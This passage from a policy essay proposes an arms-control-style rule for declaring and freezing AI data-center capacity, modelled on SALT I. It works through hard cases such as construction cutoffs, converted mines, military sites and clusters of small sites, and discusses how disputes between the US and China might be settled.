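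### An illustrative rule

A rule for data centers could combine SALT I's freeze with a register like the one in the sample treaty:

1. Each party declares every site that holds, or is being equipped to hold, more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. It reports the location, depth, power supply, cooling equipment and chips, and updates the report every 90 days.
2. After a cutoff date, no party increases its total capacity, above or below ground. It may finish buildings whose foundations were complete on that date, up to their declared capacity.
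3. A new site may only replace a declared one. The owner gives 90 days' notice before it starts digging, building or converting, and removes the old chips before switching on the new site.
4. A party may put a site underground if it declares the site before work starts and keeps the entrances, power connections and heat outlets in view.
5. No party may cover equipment in a way that prevents others from counting it, whatever the purpose of the cover.
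6. Chips that work together over a network count as one site, and those in smaller sites count toward the national total.
7. If a party refuses access to a site, the others count it at the highest capacity its power supply could support.

The threshold of 1,000 is a compromise that would exempt most small businesses but cover sites that satellites can't reliably identify. It would be too high for an agreement meant to prevent every training run above 10²⁴ operations.

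Allowing replacement makes the rule harder to check than SALT II's ban on relocating silos. But data centers wear out faster than silos, and an owner might need to move one that drones had damaged.

### Four hard cases

SALT I let each side finish silos under active construction, and a freeze on computing would probably need a similar exception. Its drafters would have to decide how far along construction must be for a site to qualify. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcement with a satellite image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the case shows why a company's announcement shouldn't be enough to qualify a site for the exception.

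Under the illustrative rule, Khazna could not have finished the building if the cutoff had fallen on the day of that image. That is harsh on an owner who has already spent a great deal, but a looser standard would reward owners who had only fenced off a field and declared it a campus. Announcing the cutoff in advance would encourage owners to pour foundations before that date. The parties could instead choose a date in the past and use archived images, some of which are free, to check what had been built by then.

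A ban on new digging would not cover a data center in a converted mine, because the excavation might be a century old. The rule therefore treats the computing as new even if the mine is old. Analysts could look for new power lines, ventilation or warm water, but a working mine may have these anyway, so only an inspection would show whether it contains a data center.

The sample treaty's 24-hour deadline would be short enough for a large site. A data center with 69,000 H100s has more than 8,600 eight-chip servers, which nobody could remove unnoticed in a day. But 24 hours would be much too long for a site just above the treaty's threshold, with three servers, unless inspectors were already watching the exits.

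Exempting military data centers would leave an obvious place to put forbidden capacity, but no government would willingly open all of them to foreign inspectors. The illustrative rule requires the owner to declare a military site's location and capacity but not its purpose. The owner could refuse inspectors access, but the other parties would then count the site as though it were full of the best available chips. If those were B200s, a site with 20 megawatts of IT power would count as about 22,000 H100-equivalents.

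This gives the owner a reason to disclose more when its real capacity is lower. It doesn't help if the government refuses to admit that the site exists. It also requires reliable figures for the power supply, which might not be available for a base with its own generators.

A hundred sites with 900 H100-equivalents each would have more computing power than a 100-megawatt building full of H100s, and none would need an individual declaration. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. It also notes that deals between AI companies and data center owners are sometimes secret, so even a complete map might not show that several sites serve one customer.

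The network clause would cover sites that train one model together, though inspectors would struggle to see that from outside. The sample treaty uses a firmer test, which also treats chips as one group if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. For unconnected sites, the parties would have to rely on sales records and chip tracking. The rule handles this case worst, and the problem will probably get harder as better chips fit the same computing into fewer rooms.

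### Who would settle doubts

Even with a good register, governments would still disagree about whether a building was finished, a mine contained servers or a net hid too many chillers. The Standing Consultative Commission is a useful model for the first stage of resolving these disputes, but it could spend years on a question, and a large data center could complete a forbidden training run in hours.

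The sample treaty instead gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and 5 days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the council could order an inspection and rule on whether there had been a violation, which the Standing Consultative Commission could not do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want certain anomalies in computing to trigger inspections automatically, because governments have historically been unwilling to request one when a great power protects the suspect. An automatic trigger would avoid that problem but produce false alarms, so the first step should probably be a request for an explanation.

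For an agreement between only the United States and China, a joint commission with engineers and a small inspection staff would be more realistic than a large agency. Each side would have to send people who can discuss chillers and chips, and the two governments' past talks on AI are not encouraging. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States brought technical experts to their 2024 meeting in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie also opposes trading chips for safety commitments, but ruling out that trade would remove one of the more obvious incentives for China to accept inspections.

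The US and China have since returned to the subject, agreeing during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In July, Asia Times (2026) described plans to discuss how to regulate powerful models, with Bessent leading the American side.

Neither government has publicly said that the incident channel announced in September is meant for declaring data centers or handling complaints about them. An American official could perhaps use it to ask about a suspicious building in China, but no agreement obliges anyone in Beijing to answer.
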